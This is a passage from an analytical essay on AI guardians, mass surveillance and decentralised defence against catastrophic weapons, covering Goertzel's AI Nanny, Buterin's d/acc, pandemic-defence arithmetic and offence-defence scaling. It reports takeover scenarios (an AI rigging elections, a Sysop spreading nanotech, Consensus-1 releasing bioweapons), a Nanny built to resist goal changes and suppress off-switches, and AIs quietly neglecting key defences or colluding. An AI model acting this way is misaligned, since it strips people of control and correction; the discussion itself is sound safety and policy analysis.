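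Yudkowsky presents the Sysop as his guess about what a friendly AI would choose, and its programmers would not make that choice for it. If the AI concluded that nobody can safely hold so much power, it would favour several independent civilisations instead. The proposal therefore leaves an enormous political decision to the AI and depends on the AI being friendly and right. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence with present methods.

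Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an "AI Nanny", a guardian that would keep humanity safe while people worked out how to create something better. He calls it "mildly superhuman", but also suggests it might be as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems everywhere and control a huge force of robots, along with self-driving cars, robot factories and automated buildings.

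The Nanny would be built to resist changing its goals or quickly increasing its intelligence. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other tasks. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

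Some of these rules could conflict. A technology that let people switch the Nanny off would threaten its other tasks, so the Nanny might have to suppress it, even though it would be the best remedy for the Nanny's own mistakes. The majority rule does little to protect an unpopular minority. The deadline is less firm than it looks, because Goertzel says people could relaunch the Nanny if they still didn't know how to build a safe successor.

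Even temporary protection could be valuable. The worked example uses a hazard rate of 0.008 a year, which gives a risk of catastrophe of about 80% over 200 years. A Nanny that stopped 99% of attacks would reduce that risk to 1.6%, not counting any danger from the Nanny itself. What happened afterwards would depend on the Nanny's successor.

**AI police.** *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) includes a worldwide surveillance system among several ways to stop anyone from creating a dangerous AI. Turchin favours running it with narrow AI, which handles only particular tasks, such as recognising faces or predicting crimes. Such a system would be easier to control than a Nanny because it would have no wider plans of its own, and the people using it would keep the power to decide.

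Its targets might also be easier to find. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories worldwide, each costing billions of dollars, and only thousands of large data centres. Watching these places would not require a camera on every person. They add that enough computers may already exist to build a dangerous AI, so controlling the factories alone could come too late. The larger weakness of narrow AI is that it can look only for dangers somebody has taught it to recognise, and a recipe for ruin might be completely new.

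In Savulescu and Persson's God Machine thought experiment, a computer monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes when someone is about to do something grossly immoral, such as commit murder. It changes the person's intention without them noticing. People can still tell small lies and break minor promises.

The God Machine would stop a plot at the earliest possible moment by changing the plotter's mind, and nobody would go to prison by mistake. But false alarms would be almost impossible to detect. People who are wrongly arrested can complain, but anyone whose mind the machine wrongly changed would believe they had simply decided differently, so nobody outside the machine could measure its error rate.

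### Goertzel's five premises

Goertzel bases the case for a Nanny on five premises. The last is a value judgement, and he regards the others as likely but uncertain:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology around the world and prevent extreme dangers.
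4. An AI Nanny is much easier to create than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity, a transformation of the world by intelligence far beyond the human level.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel claims that nobody can halt technology. He predicts that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity. That is plausible for a general halt, but narrower restraint has sometimes worked, as when biologists abandoned mirror life. Goertzel doubts that regulators are quick or sophisticated enough to enforce selective bans, and thinks that doing so would take some form of Nanny. His claim therefore applies only to present institutions, since the Nanny itself would have to hold technology back.

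To support the premise of growing destructive power, he asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining a terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo shows that such an alliance is possible, but the group killed far fewer people than it wanted to. Hanson's complaint about missing data also applies here. The premise is a reasonable forecast for biology, where knowledge is getting much easier to obtain, but it fits nuclear weapons poorly while fissile material remains scarce.

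The claim that people will be unable to monitor technology is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's reply to critics who say the Nanny's surveillance would be too hard to build. He replies that surveillance technology is advancing very fast, and cites David Brin's *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If so, governments could have the same cameras as the Nanny. They might still be unable to make sense of all the recordings, but narrow AI could help with that. Rapid progress in surveillance therefore supports giving the police better tools more clearly than it supports putting an AI in charge.

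People's opinions about a lasting restriction on technology depend on what they hope to gain from the technology. Goertzel wants an end to involuntary death and the chance to merge with far greater minds. Someone content with today's technology might accept a permanent ban or a permanent guardian. The Nanny would also reduce the harm of waiting by helping to end disease and scarcity. Goertzel accepts that if researchers learned how to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, people might have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience.

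Even if all five premises are true, they do not establish Goertzel's conclusion that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea, because other defences might be enough and the Nanny might add more risk than it removed. He recognises that what matters is how the Nanny compares with the alternatives, and invites readers to suggest a realistic option they find less odious.

### Would a Nanny be easier to build?

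Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have made the most direct technical challenge to the premise that a Nanny is easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. According to LessWrong, they suggested that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully friendly AI. If they are right, the Nanny would gain humanity little time, because anyone able to build it safely could almost build the friendly superintelligence.

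A stronger version of this objection is that a Nanny would be harder to build than a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. Goertzel calls this "wholly implausible". He argues that nobody knows how to guarantee that such a superintelligence would keep its original goals, or how to predict something massively more intelligent than its makers. The Nanny would avoid the problem by not radically changing itself, though building it would still be a very large and difficult engineering project.

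That removes one hard problem but leaves several others, including how to state the Nanny's goals correctly. Goertzel admits that this has no perfect solution. He relies on the Nanny being willing to listen when told it has misunderstood, but accepts that it could misunderstand that instruction too. He also imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it can't be undone, but he replies only "Oops" and offers no remedy.

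To explain how the Nanny would stop people from secretly building something smarter, Goertzel compares it to a person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison suggests that the Nanny would be intelligent enough to police people effectively, but also that people would have little hope of supervising it.

He expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down and inspect, which would make it fairly easy to turn into a Nanny. He thought this might be harder with a brain-like system whose makers only weakly understood how it worked. The leading AI systems of 2026 are closer to this harder case. They are not copies of the brain, but they are huge neural networks that learn from data, and their makers do not understand well how they work internally.

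The force of Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection depends on what the guardian has to do. A system that watches chip factories or checks DNA orders doesn't need superhuman intelligence, so it avoids most of the problems they raise. A system that must recognise an unknown weapon in a home workshop, outwit a government and act without waiting for permission needs much more general intelligence. A full AI guardian would be a system of the second kind, for which Goertzel's answer is only partly convincing.

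### How a guardian would gain its position

Goertzel sees two ways to install a Nanny. The most powerful governments could agree to it, which would take far more cooperation than exists today, or one party could build it and switch it on without asking anyone else.

Creating the guardian by consent would make it more legitimate, but a single state's refusal could block it. If nine nuclear states each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all nine would agree would be only 39%. They would also have to settle who gives up power first, the dispute that defeated the Baruch Plan.

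For some technologies, every other country would have to agree as well. Bostrom considers a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious release. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would then endanger everyone. He compares such a state to a failed one that shelters pirates and terrorists. Governments that had accepted the guardian might therefore force it on those that had not.

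Turchin and colleagues make a similar point about a United Nations agency with the power to stop dangerous AI projects. To succeed, the agency would need to be able to use force, possibly including cyber or even nuclear weapons, and would amount to a world government for that one purpose. They expect it to get hardly any support unless a spectacular accident happens first, such as an AI-driven computer virus crashing hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants.

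Governments could also develop the guardian together. Turchin and colleagues mention an "AI CERN", modelled on the European physics laboratory. Goertzel wants an open, international and democratic project, partly to make it less likely that programmers would secretly make the Nanny obey only them. He points out that even the suspicion of a secret password could lead others to kidnap and torture the developers.

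It would be faster for one party to impose the guardian alone. A dominant superpower could do this, and Bostrom accepts such a power as a possible source of global authority. Turchin and colleagues describe how a nuclear power might reach that position by using narrow AI to strengthen its ability to strike first, then unifying the world before anyone had built a superintelligence. They warn that such plans give governments a reason to militarise AI.

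A superintelligence might take power without an army. Turchin and colleagues cite a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which an AI earns a fortune and then takes power by rigging elections and organising coups. They also imagine an AI so good at finding agreements that benefit everyone that governments choose to rely on it. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI develops nanotechnology as quickly as it can, becomes the Sysop and spreads its machines across the Earth. It then offers people a choice between living as software and remaining on Earth as they are, but they don't get to vote on whether there should be a Sysop.

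Such a takeover could start the kind of war the guardian was meant to prevent. *The Singleton Paradox* argues that an AI singleton might free humanity from war or trigger a catastrophic war between those who already had a working singleton and those still trying to build one.

A guardian might also emerge through gradual delegation, without anyone deciding to create it. Bostrom expects that surveillance could spread because it helps companies target advertisements, parents protect children and authoritarian governments suppress opposition. Decisions could pass to AI in the same way. Officers with 8 million alarms to review would be tempted to accept the software's recommendations, and a government short of money might later remove the officers.

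A guardian built after a dangerous discovery might come too late. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining the following week how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or even hours to act, while a system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

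Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez that compulsory home cameras would be hard to remove and very useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse them, even if the police had used them only with a warrant and obeyed the law scrupulously for years. Bostrom accepts that a standby system like this could make oppression more likely. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one that frightened governments would otherwise rush to build in a crisis. This defence is weaker for an AI guardian that resists changes to its goals, because people could not leave its powers unused and reconsider later.

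## Decentralised defence and whether it can keep up

A guardian would protect people by finding attackers in time, but defence can also work by making attacks fail. If every school and office cleaned its air and every power station ran software without exploitable flaws, an undetected attacker might do little damage.

This approach avoids many of the difficulties of preventive policing. Air filters work without anyone having to tell a plotter from a vaccine researcher, so there is no risk of accusing an innocent person. They work whether the germ comes from a lone expert, a government, a laboratory accident or nature. Thousands of owners can install them without anyone's permission, and if one breaks, the others keep working. Making attacks a hundred times less likely to succeed lowers the risk as much as intercepting 99% of them.

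Decentralised defence is protection by many people, firms and states acting independently. It could make a guardian unnecessary if it is ready in time, somebody pays for it, and it works against every weapon that could devastate civilisation.

### Watchers that watch each other

Some dangers may still call for surveillance. Peterson and colleagues want to provide it without giving any institution control of it. They reject traditional surveillance from above because it tends to lead to abuse. Brin's alternative, in which citizens also watch the authorities, could limit abuse but would destroy privacy. Peterson and colleagues prefer a network of automatic monitors that would reveal information to people only when something crossed a tripwire, a clear criterion that everyone had agreed on beforehand. One tripwire could be a match between a DNA sequence and a list of known pathogens.

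They cite an early experiment by William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency. His ThinThread system encrypted data about individuals, and officials could read it only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. The agency could apparently build the safeguards, but nothing prevented it from dropping them.

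Peterson and colleagues therefore want the same open design and mutual monitoring as for an active shield. All of this depends on secure computers, because an attacker who took over the monitors would gain a ready-made surveillance system. They say most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which gives each program access only to the files and devices it needs. A modern example of secure software is seL4, the core of an operating system, with a mathematical proof of its security. To the extent that such a proof holds, it applies however intelligent the attacker is.

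The proof assumes the hardware behaves as its designers specified, but a manufacturer could secretly build a trap door into a chip. Peterson and colleagues suggest laying out the circuits differently on each chip, so that nobody could corrupt most of them without leaving visible traces. But such chips would be at least ten times slower, and they note that even a 3% overhead is usually enough to prevent wide adoption of secure software. They hope secure systems can grow alongside insecure ones and gradually replace them, much as building codes make a city safer from earthquakes by requiring owners to reinforce old buildings when they renovate.

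A complete network would have the same "effective monopoly of force" as the active shield. It would enforce rules against coercion and take immediate physical action against malfunctioning monitors. Because its power would extend even over governments, it would function mostly as a guardian.

The main difference would be who controlled it. No president or company alone could give it new orders, and an official who wanted to spy on an opponent would find the data locked. These are valuable protections, but somebody would still have to write the tripwires and update them for new weapons. A coalition that controlled most of the monitors might declare the rest faulty. If all the monitors ran the same code, one undiscovered flaw could affect them all.

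Peterson and colleagues take the US Constitution as a model, and their proposal is best understood as a guardian bound by a constitution. The framers tried to prevent tyranny, which is easier than designing a perfect government, by dividing power among institutions with opposing interests. Peterson and colleagues accept that this makes decisions slower. The trade-off may be worthwhile for surveillance, but slow decisions could be a serious weakness against replicators that double every few minutes.

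### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rely much less on surveillance. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", a programme to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), covers physical, biological and cyber defence, and "info defence", which helps people resist deception.

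Buterin closely links easy defence with political freedom. Small communities can survive without a powerful ruler if people can easily protect themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects constant conflict until the strongest party takes over as everyone's protector. Technologies that make defence easier would therefore reduce the danger and weaken the case for a guardian.

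He distrusts centralised protection partly because central authorities can cause the danger. He points out that governments funded risky virus research that may have led to Covid-19, and that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed, so the second example is stronger.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) is Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman AI may kill nearly everyone by 2030. He sums up his preference as "armor the sheep" instead of "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that armour is better where it is feasible, but he would choose between the two approaches case by case. He argues that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical.

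### Getting the order right

Buterin's programme overlaps with differential technological development, Bostrom's name for the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. His examples of protective work include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and ways to detect secret weapons programmes. He would discourage work on climate engineering that would let individuals drastically change the climate.

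The principle can matter even if people eventually invent everything that is possible. Suppose a weapon appears in 2040 and the defence against it in 2045. At the worked example's rate of 0.008 catastrophes a year, the risk of a catastrophe in those five years is about 4%. Bringing the defence forward to 2042 would reduce that to 1.6%. But if so many willing outsiders learned to use the weapon that the rate rose to 0.8 a year, the same change would reduce the risk only from 98% to 80%, so the defence would need to be ready before the weapon.

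Researchers often can't tell in advance which technologies will help defenders most. Software that finds security flaws, like DNA synthesis, can be used to protect or to harm. Bostrom accepts that his principle is difficult to apply, though he thinks some cases are obvious. The principle also allows centralised protection, so a better system for detecting secret laboratories could satisfy it but fail Buterin's test if only one government controlled the system.

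### A virus that infects six others

A released pathogen is the most important test of decentralised defence, because intercepting 99% of attacks would not be enough if each of the rest could kill billions. For example, a new airborne virus to which nobody is immune might spread from each infected person to six others on average without precautions. To shrink the outbreak, defences would have to bring that number below one, which means preventing more than five-sixths (about 83%) of transmission.

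Several measures can achieve this together. Two independent measures that each block 60% of transmission leave 40% of 40%, or 16%. Each case then infects 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 others. If there were 1,000 cases when both measures took effect, about 24,000 more people would catch the virus before it died out. A third such measure would reduce the number infected by each case to 0.38, and the number of further cases to about 620.

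People could easily underestimate the first measure. In a simple epidemic model, a virus eventually reaches more than 99% of the population if each case infects six others. With one measure in place, each case infects 2.4 others and the virus still reaches 88%. Adding the second measure would stop the epidemic, but someone who judged the first by its result alone might conclude that it was hardly worth having and never install the second.

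But the margin is thin. If each of the two measures blocked 55% instead of 60%, each case would infect about 1.2 others, and the number of new cases would grow sevenfold in ten rounds of infection.

The measures also have to protect different places or people. Suppose air cleaning and masks each block 90% of transmission where people use them, and each covers two-thirds of the places where people meet. Each then blocks 60% of transmission overall. If they are spread independently, each case again infects 0.96 others on average. But if the same third of places has neither, 34% of transmission remains and each case infects about two others. This overlap is realistic because a poor country or a badly run institution may lack every kind of protection.

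### What the defences can do today

Buterin guesses that better air could reduce transmission fourfold. Prompt testing, so that infected people know to stay at home, could reduce it threefold, and strengthening the immune defences of the airways could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. The product is an 18-fold reduction, though he puts the total at 10 to 20 times. He says this would stop even measles from spreading. But in a population without immunity, a person with measles infects an estimated 12 to 18 others, so a tenfold reduction would not be enough. Against the virus in the example, a fourfold reduction from better air alone would leave each case infecting 1.5 others.

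**Masks** are the quickest of these measures to hand out. A well-fitted N95 mask filters out at least 95% of the particles used to test it, but the effect on a population depends on how many people wear one properly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers promoted masks in about 300 Bangladeshi villages and compared them with a similar number of others. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. Most people still went without masks, and those who wore them had cloth or surgical masks, which filter less well than N95s. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well masks would work if everyone had a good one and feared for their life.

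Reusable respirators could protect the workers who supply food, water and electricity. If each cost $40, equipping 50 million workers would cost $2 billion. The stockpile would have to exist before an attack, because factories might not be able to make and deliver the respirators during a fast epidemic.

**Cleaner air** protects people who take no precautions themselves. In a well-mixed room, raising the supply of clean air from 1.5 to 6 room volumes an hour cuts the concentration of airborne virus to about a quarter. This matches Buterin's guess of a fourfold gain, but cleaner air does less for two people talking face to face. Since 2023, American health authorities have recommended at least five room volumes an hour, counting both fresh and filtered air. Many buildings fall short, and improving them can mean buying filters, using more electricity or replacing a ventilation system.

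Far-UVC light could clean the air faster. Its wavelength, around 222 nanometres, is short enough to damage germs but too short to penetrate far into living skin or eyes. In a room-sized test chamber, lamps reduced the amount of airborne bacteria by about 98% while researchers kept adding more. That is very promising, but trials would still have to show how much the lamps reduce infections among people. Few buildings have the lamps, which also produce a little ozone that ventilation has to remove.

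**Early detection** increases the value of the other measures. Standard PCR tests look for sequences that scientists already know, so they can miss a new virus. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. SecureBio already runs such a programme in the United States. The extra warning may be modest, though. If each round of infection takes five days, detecting the example virus at 1,000 cases instead of 100,000 gives less than two weeks' extra warning. If other measures have already reduced the number of people each case infects to 2.4, the extra warning is almost four weeks.

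**Vaccines** are getting faster to develop but may still arrive late. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, the first human trial of a vaccine began in March, and Britain approved one in December. Governments and vaccine developers now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Without precautions, the example virus would go from 1,000 cases to 100 million new cases per round in just over a month. To delay this for 100 days, other measures would have to keep each case from infecting more than about 1.8 others. People would then need to make and distribute billions of doses.

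Esvelt's "delay, detect, defend" strategy (2022) starts from this problem. He fears that attackers could release several pandemic viruses at once in busy travel hubs, and that vaccines would come too late. To delay such attacks, he would restrict dangerous research and screen DNA orders. To detect them, he would use sequencing that can find any virus. For defence, he would rely on good protective equipment for essential workers and cleaner indoor air, including germicidal light, because these work even against unidentified viruses. The same measure would then stop many different pathogens. Sotos's argument that civilisation could remain exposed for thousands of years assumes otherwise.

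Buterin imagines how this might work in 2042. A new virus appears that might have been five times worse than Covid-19. Within a day of scientists identifying it, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the pandemic is over in two months.

The story depends on good air filtering already being in place. Suppose filtering reduces the number of people each case infects from 6, the figure in the example, to 1.5, and people who follow the advice infect nobody. Then 60% compliance brings the number down to 0.6, and even 35% would be just enough to make the outbreak shrink. Without the filtering, 60% compliance would leave each case infecting 2.4 others. Buildings that protect people automatically therefore make a society much less dependent on public trust in an emergency.

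### When more spending favours the defender

Attackers will improve too, so defenders need to know what happens when both sides get better. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change when both sides double their spending, even if neither invents anything.

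They begin with a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. They then choose a level of success, *S*, and measure how easy the attack is:

*ease of attack = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S)*

If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio of defence spending to attack spending is one third. If both sides must double their spending to get the same outcome, the ratio stays at one third. But if defeating a $2 million defence costs $10 million, the ratio falls to one fifth, and growth has favoured the defender.

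Garfinkel and Dafoe model ground invasions and cyberattacks and find the same pattern in both. Growth in investment favours the attacker at first, but favours the defender once investment is high enough. Early growth mainly helps attackers find and exploit gaps, but the defender eventually closes nearly all of them. A wall along half a border does little good because an army can march around it, so a complete wall is far more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany got around the Maginot Line, France's eastern fortifications, partly because France had not extended it along the Belgian border. Cost was a significant reason France had not done so.

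In cybersecurity, as War on the Rocks explains, better tools for finding flaws help attackers first, but in the long run the defender finds every flaw that anyone can find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides search independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker will have on average 9 that the defender has missed. If better tools let each side find 50, that number rises to 25, but it falls to zero once both sides can find all 100.

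| Chance that the attacker finds each flaw | Chance that the defender finds it | Usable flaws, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

When both sides go from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50%, the defender fixes five times as many but becomes more vulnerable. Further progress helps the defender only after that. Even when both sides find 99%, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one usable flaw, which matters a great deal if one is enough.

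Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern holds for missile defence, though it may hold for defence against drone swarms. Something like it probably holds for airborne disease, because a virus can still spread elsewhere if only a few buildings are protected, but protecting nearly all of them can end the outbreak. If so, a partial programme could cost a great deal and achieve little.

### A head start for cyber defenders

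The last two rows of the table show why it matters who gets better tools first. Cyber defence is a good test of this because AI can already find and fix real flaws.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for such systems that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and seven teams' AI systems searched for them without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws, about 77% of the total, and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. An average task cost about $152. The best AI models of 2026 are considerably more capable, so defenders can search important software cheaply.

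Finding a software flaw protects users only if they install the repair. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Attackers can also study a published repair to learn what was wrong. A head start of a few months over attackers may therefore be enough for a company that updates its servers automatically, but far too short for a hospital with old equipment.

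In the long run, Buterin expects developers to use AI to find all the dangerous flaws in a program before they release it, and critical systems to have proofs that certain kinds of attack are impossible. He cites an AI-compiled survey showing a decline in bugs per 1,000 lines of code. This is weak evidence, and he admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. He expects many flaws to remain in less important software, because companies will use the savings to write more code.

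Defences can also be deployed faster in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can patch a billion devices overnight, but installing air filters in a billion rooms would take much longer. So even if defenders made good use of a head start in cybersecurity, they might not be able to do the same against a biological virus.

### Who pays for the defence

Someone who installs germ-killing lamps also protects the people their visitors might otherwise have infected, but those people pay nothing. Nielsen says many forms of safety resemble public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute, and that markets supply too little of them. He thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem.

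Suppose lamps for an office cost $1,000 a year. The owner gains $400 because staff take fewer days off sick, and the rest of the city gains $1,500. The total benefit of $1,900 exceeds the cost, but an owner who considers only the company's accounts will not buy the lamps. A subsidy of just over $600 would change that decision. Nielsen also mentions taxing technologies that harm others, and suggests an "AI danger tax". Future harms would be hard to price, since nobody knows how likely they are.

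Buterin has worked on several ways of paying for public goods without letting officials choose the projects. In quadratic funding, a common fund tops up small donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations would receive $10,000, if the fund had enough money, while a project with one $100 donation would receive only $100. This rewards wide support, but Buterin accepts that it can become a popularity contest and neglect work that the public never sees, which includes much of defence.

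He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Companies would then have a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. Liability is a limited deterrent, though, because no company could pay for a civilisational disaster, and its managers might expect that no court would be left to hear the case. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers could charge careless companies more before anything goes wrong.

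Another reply is that many defences are useful even if no catastrophe threatens. Cleaner air reduces ordinary colds and flu, and secure software prevents theft. Buterin thinks the tools that help people survive generally also help them thrive. These everyday benefits make air filters easier to fund than a stock of respirators that people may never use.

Peterson and colleagues complain that organisations usually respond to a major computer breach by putting more effort into familiar methods that do not work. Small projects can get away with weak security because attackers prefer bigger targets. By the time a project is big enough to attract them, rebuilding it would be very expensive.

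The public-good objection is serious, but answering it does not require an AI guardian. Governments already make builders install sprinklers and fire doors, and could also make them install equipment that cleans the air. Such rules rely on public authority, but many different people would still do the work and control the equipment. Countries that could not afford the equipment would need help, and richer countries would have a selfish reason to provide it because viruses cross borders.

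### Defence in every domain

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make the more fundamental objection that if powerful AI spreads widely, defence would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction it helps people make. They call this "a very strong requirement" and think biological weapons in particular may be much easier to make than to stop. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

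If there were ten such weapons and each had a 95% chance of meeting an adequate defence, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 60%. Deterrence offers little help, because the threat of retaliation cannot frighten a terrorist who expects to die.

Supporters of decentralised defence can answer that they don't need perfect protection in every domain, because an attack has to pass through several stages and a control at one stage can make up for weak protection at another. Buildings can't withstand a nuclear explosion at any reasonable price, but the scarcity of fissile material has kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists. DNA screening could likewise reduce the number of viruses that masks and filters have to stop. Barnett and Scher accept that controls on dangerous supplies would make decentralised defence more viable, but say the controls would probably require much more government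 involvement.

An AI guardian would also have to stop every kind of catastrophic attack, including some that its designers had never imagined. It could arrest an attacker before the weapon existed, whereas protective measures have to withstand the weapon itself. But a weakness in the guardian could expose every domain at once.

Some attacks may be impractical to defend against once someone has the means to carry them out. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, people could live further apart or underground, but they would have to give up cities. Buterin admits that the biological defences he proposes would not cover mirror life, though he expects people to find ways of defending against it. If they could not, they would have to prevent anyone from making it.

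Kokotajlo's comparison with murder is strongest where no defence against a weapon is possible, because somebody then has to stop the attackers before they use it. An ordinary police force with a narrow task, such as watching the few laboratories able to make the weapon, might still be enough. Only a weapon that was cheap to make, hard to detect and impossible to survive would support the case for watching everyone.

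### When a shield looks like a threat

Better defences can create new dangers between states, because they can weaken a rival's deterrent. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that research on war mostly contradicts the idea behind defensive acceleration, because few technologies inherently favour defence. On this view, their effects depend on strategy and politics, and peace comes from statecraft. The essay makes a partial exception for biotechnology and some features of AI, where it describes careful defensive work as very promising.

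*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* adds that a partial shift towards defence might make states worse off. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because cheap forces can keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. They do worst in between, where they must spend heavily to deter each other and any war is large. A programme that moved the world from an extreme attacker's advantage to a moderate one could therefore increase suffering.

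This model concerns states that weigh the costs of war, so it does not apply to terrorists who want to kill everyone. The warning applies to missile shields, drone swarms and active shields, which their owners could also use to support an attack. An air filter in a Chinese school does not threaten the United States, and defensive programmes can avoid much of this problem by starting with protection that, like the filter, has no plausible use in war.

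### Many AIs and no leader

The attackers discussed so far have been people, perhaps with AI helping them. *AI 2027* describes a harder case. In its worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then activates them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely change, even though medicine has cured cancer by then. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. These defences could deter an attack even if they did not guarantee victory, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk one that could partly fail.

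He lists three conditions for this to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must control enough of the world's physical security that Consensus-1 does not command it all. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all the defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. To meet the last condition, he wants people to run their own AI on their own devices to warn them of manipulation.

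Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people would be asking the AIs planning the attack, or closely related ones, to build the defences. Those AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. The researcher Tom Davidson responds on the same forum that human experts could list promising defences themselves and become suspicious if an AI kept missing the best ones. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what those gaps meant.

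They also disagree about how close the competitors must be. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, and would feel more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson thinks six months might be acceptable, because building physical infrastructure takes years, whichever AI is in charge. This argument is stronger for an attack that needs millions of robots than for one that needs only a virus.

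Having many AIs helps most if they fail independently. If each of five leading systems had a 70% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that at least one was trustworthy would be 99.8%. But the researcher Abram Demski points out that companies train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If one flaw affected them all, the chance would be no better than 70%. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, warns that several hostile AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. One of them might instead side with people against the others, but people could not reliably check its promises.

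Peterson and colleagues nevertheless prefer many AIs that serve different people and restrain one another. They compare this to today's society, where companies and governments are more capable than any individual but none controls everything. They argue that designers who know enough to give a single superintelligence the right goals should also be able to stop it from taking over and distribute its abilities more widely. That may be true of a careful group working alone, but a careless rival could still build an AI with neither safeguard.

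Wider access to AI also helps attackers. Buterin wants capable AI to spread so that no one gets far ahead, while Barnett and Scher expect openly released models to greatly increase the danger from malicious people. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on the weapon. More AI could favour defenders in cyberspace once they can repair flaws quickly, but it could help attackers in biology while most buildings remain unprotected.

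Buterin accepts that defences may need more time than rapid AI progress allows. If liability rules were not enough, he would give the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. This is a centralised power, though a much narrower one than a guardian's, and he sees it as temporary. He expects anything a supercomputer can do today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

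Simple physical defences that people put in place early, such as filters and respirators, do not depend on the loyalty of an AI built later, as long as no computer controls them. A hostile AI could still attack the power supply or choose another weapon, but it would be too late to quietly stop people from inventing the equipment.

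## The risks a guardian adds and how to weigh them

Unlike an air filter, an AI guardian could act against the people it protects or be taken over by a dictator, so the case for building one depends on *g*, the risk that the guardian adds. That risk has at least five sources: wrong goals, capture by a small group, bad rules that nobody can change, a breakdown, and a war over its installation. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 23%.

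### Wrong goals

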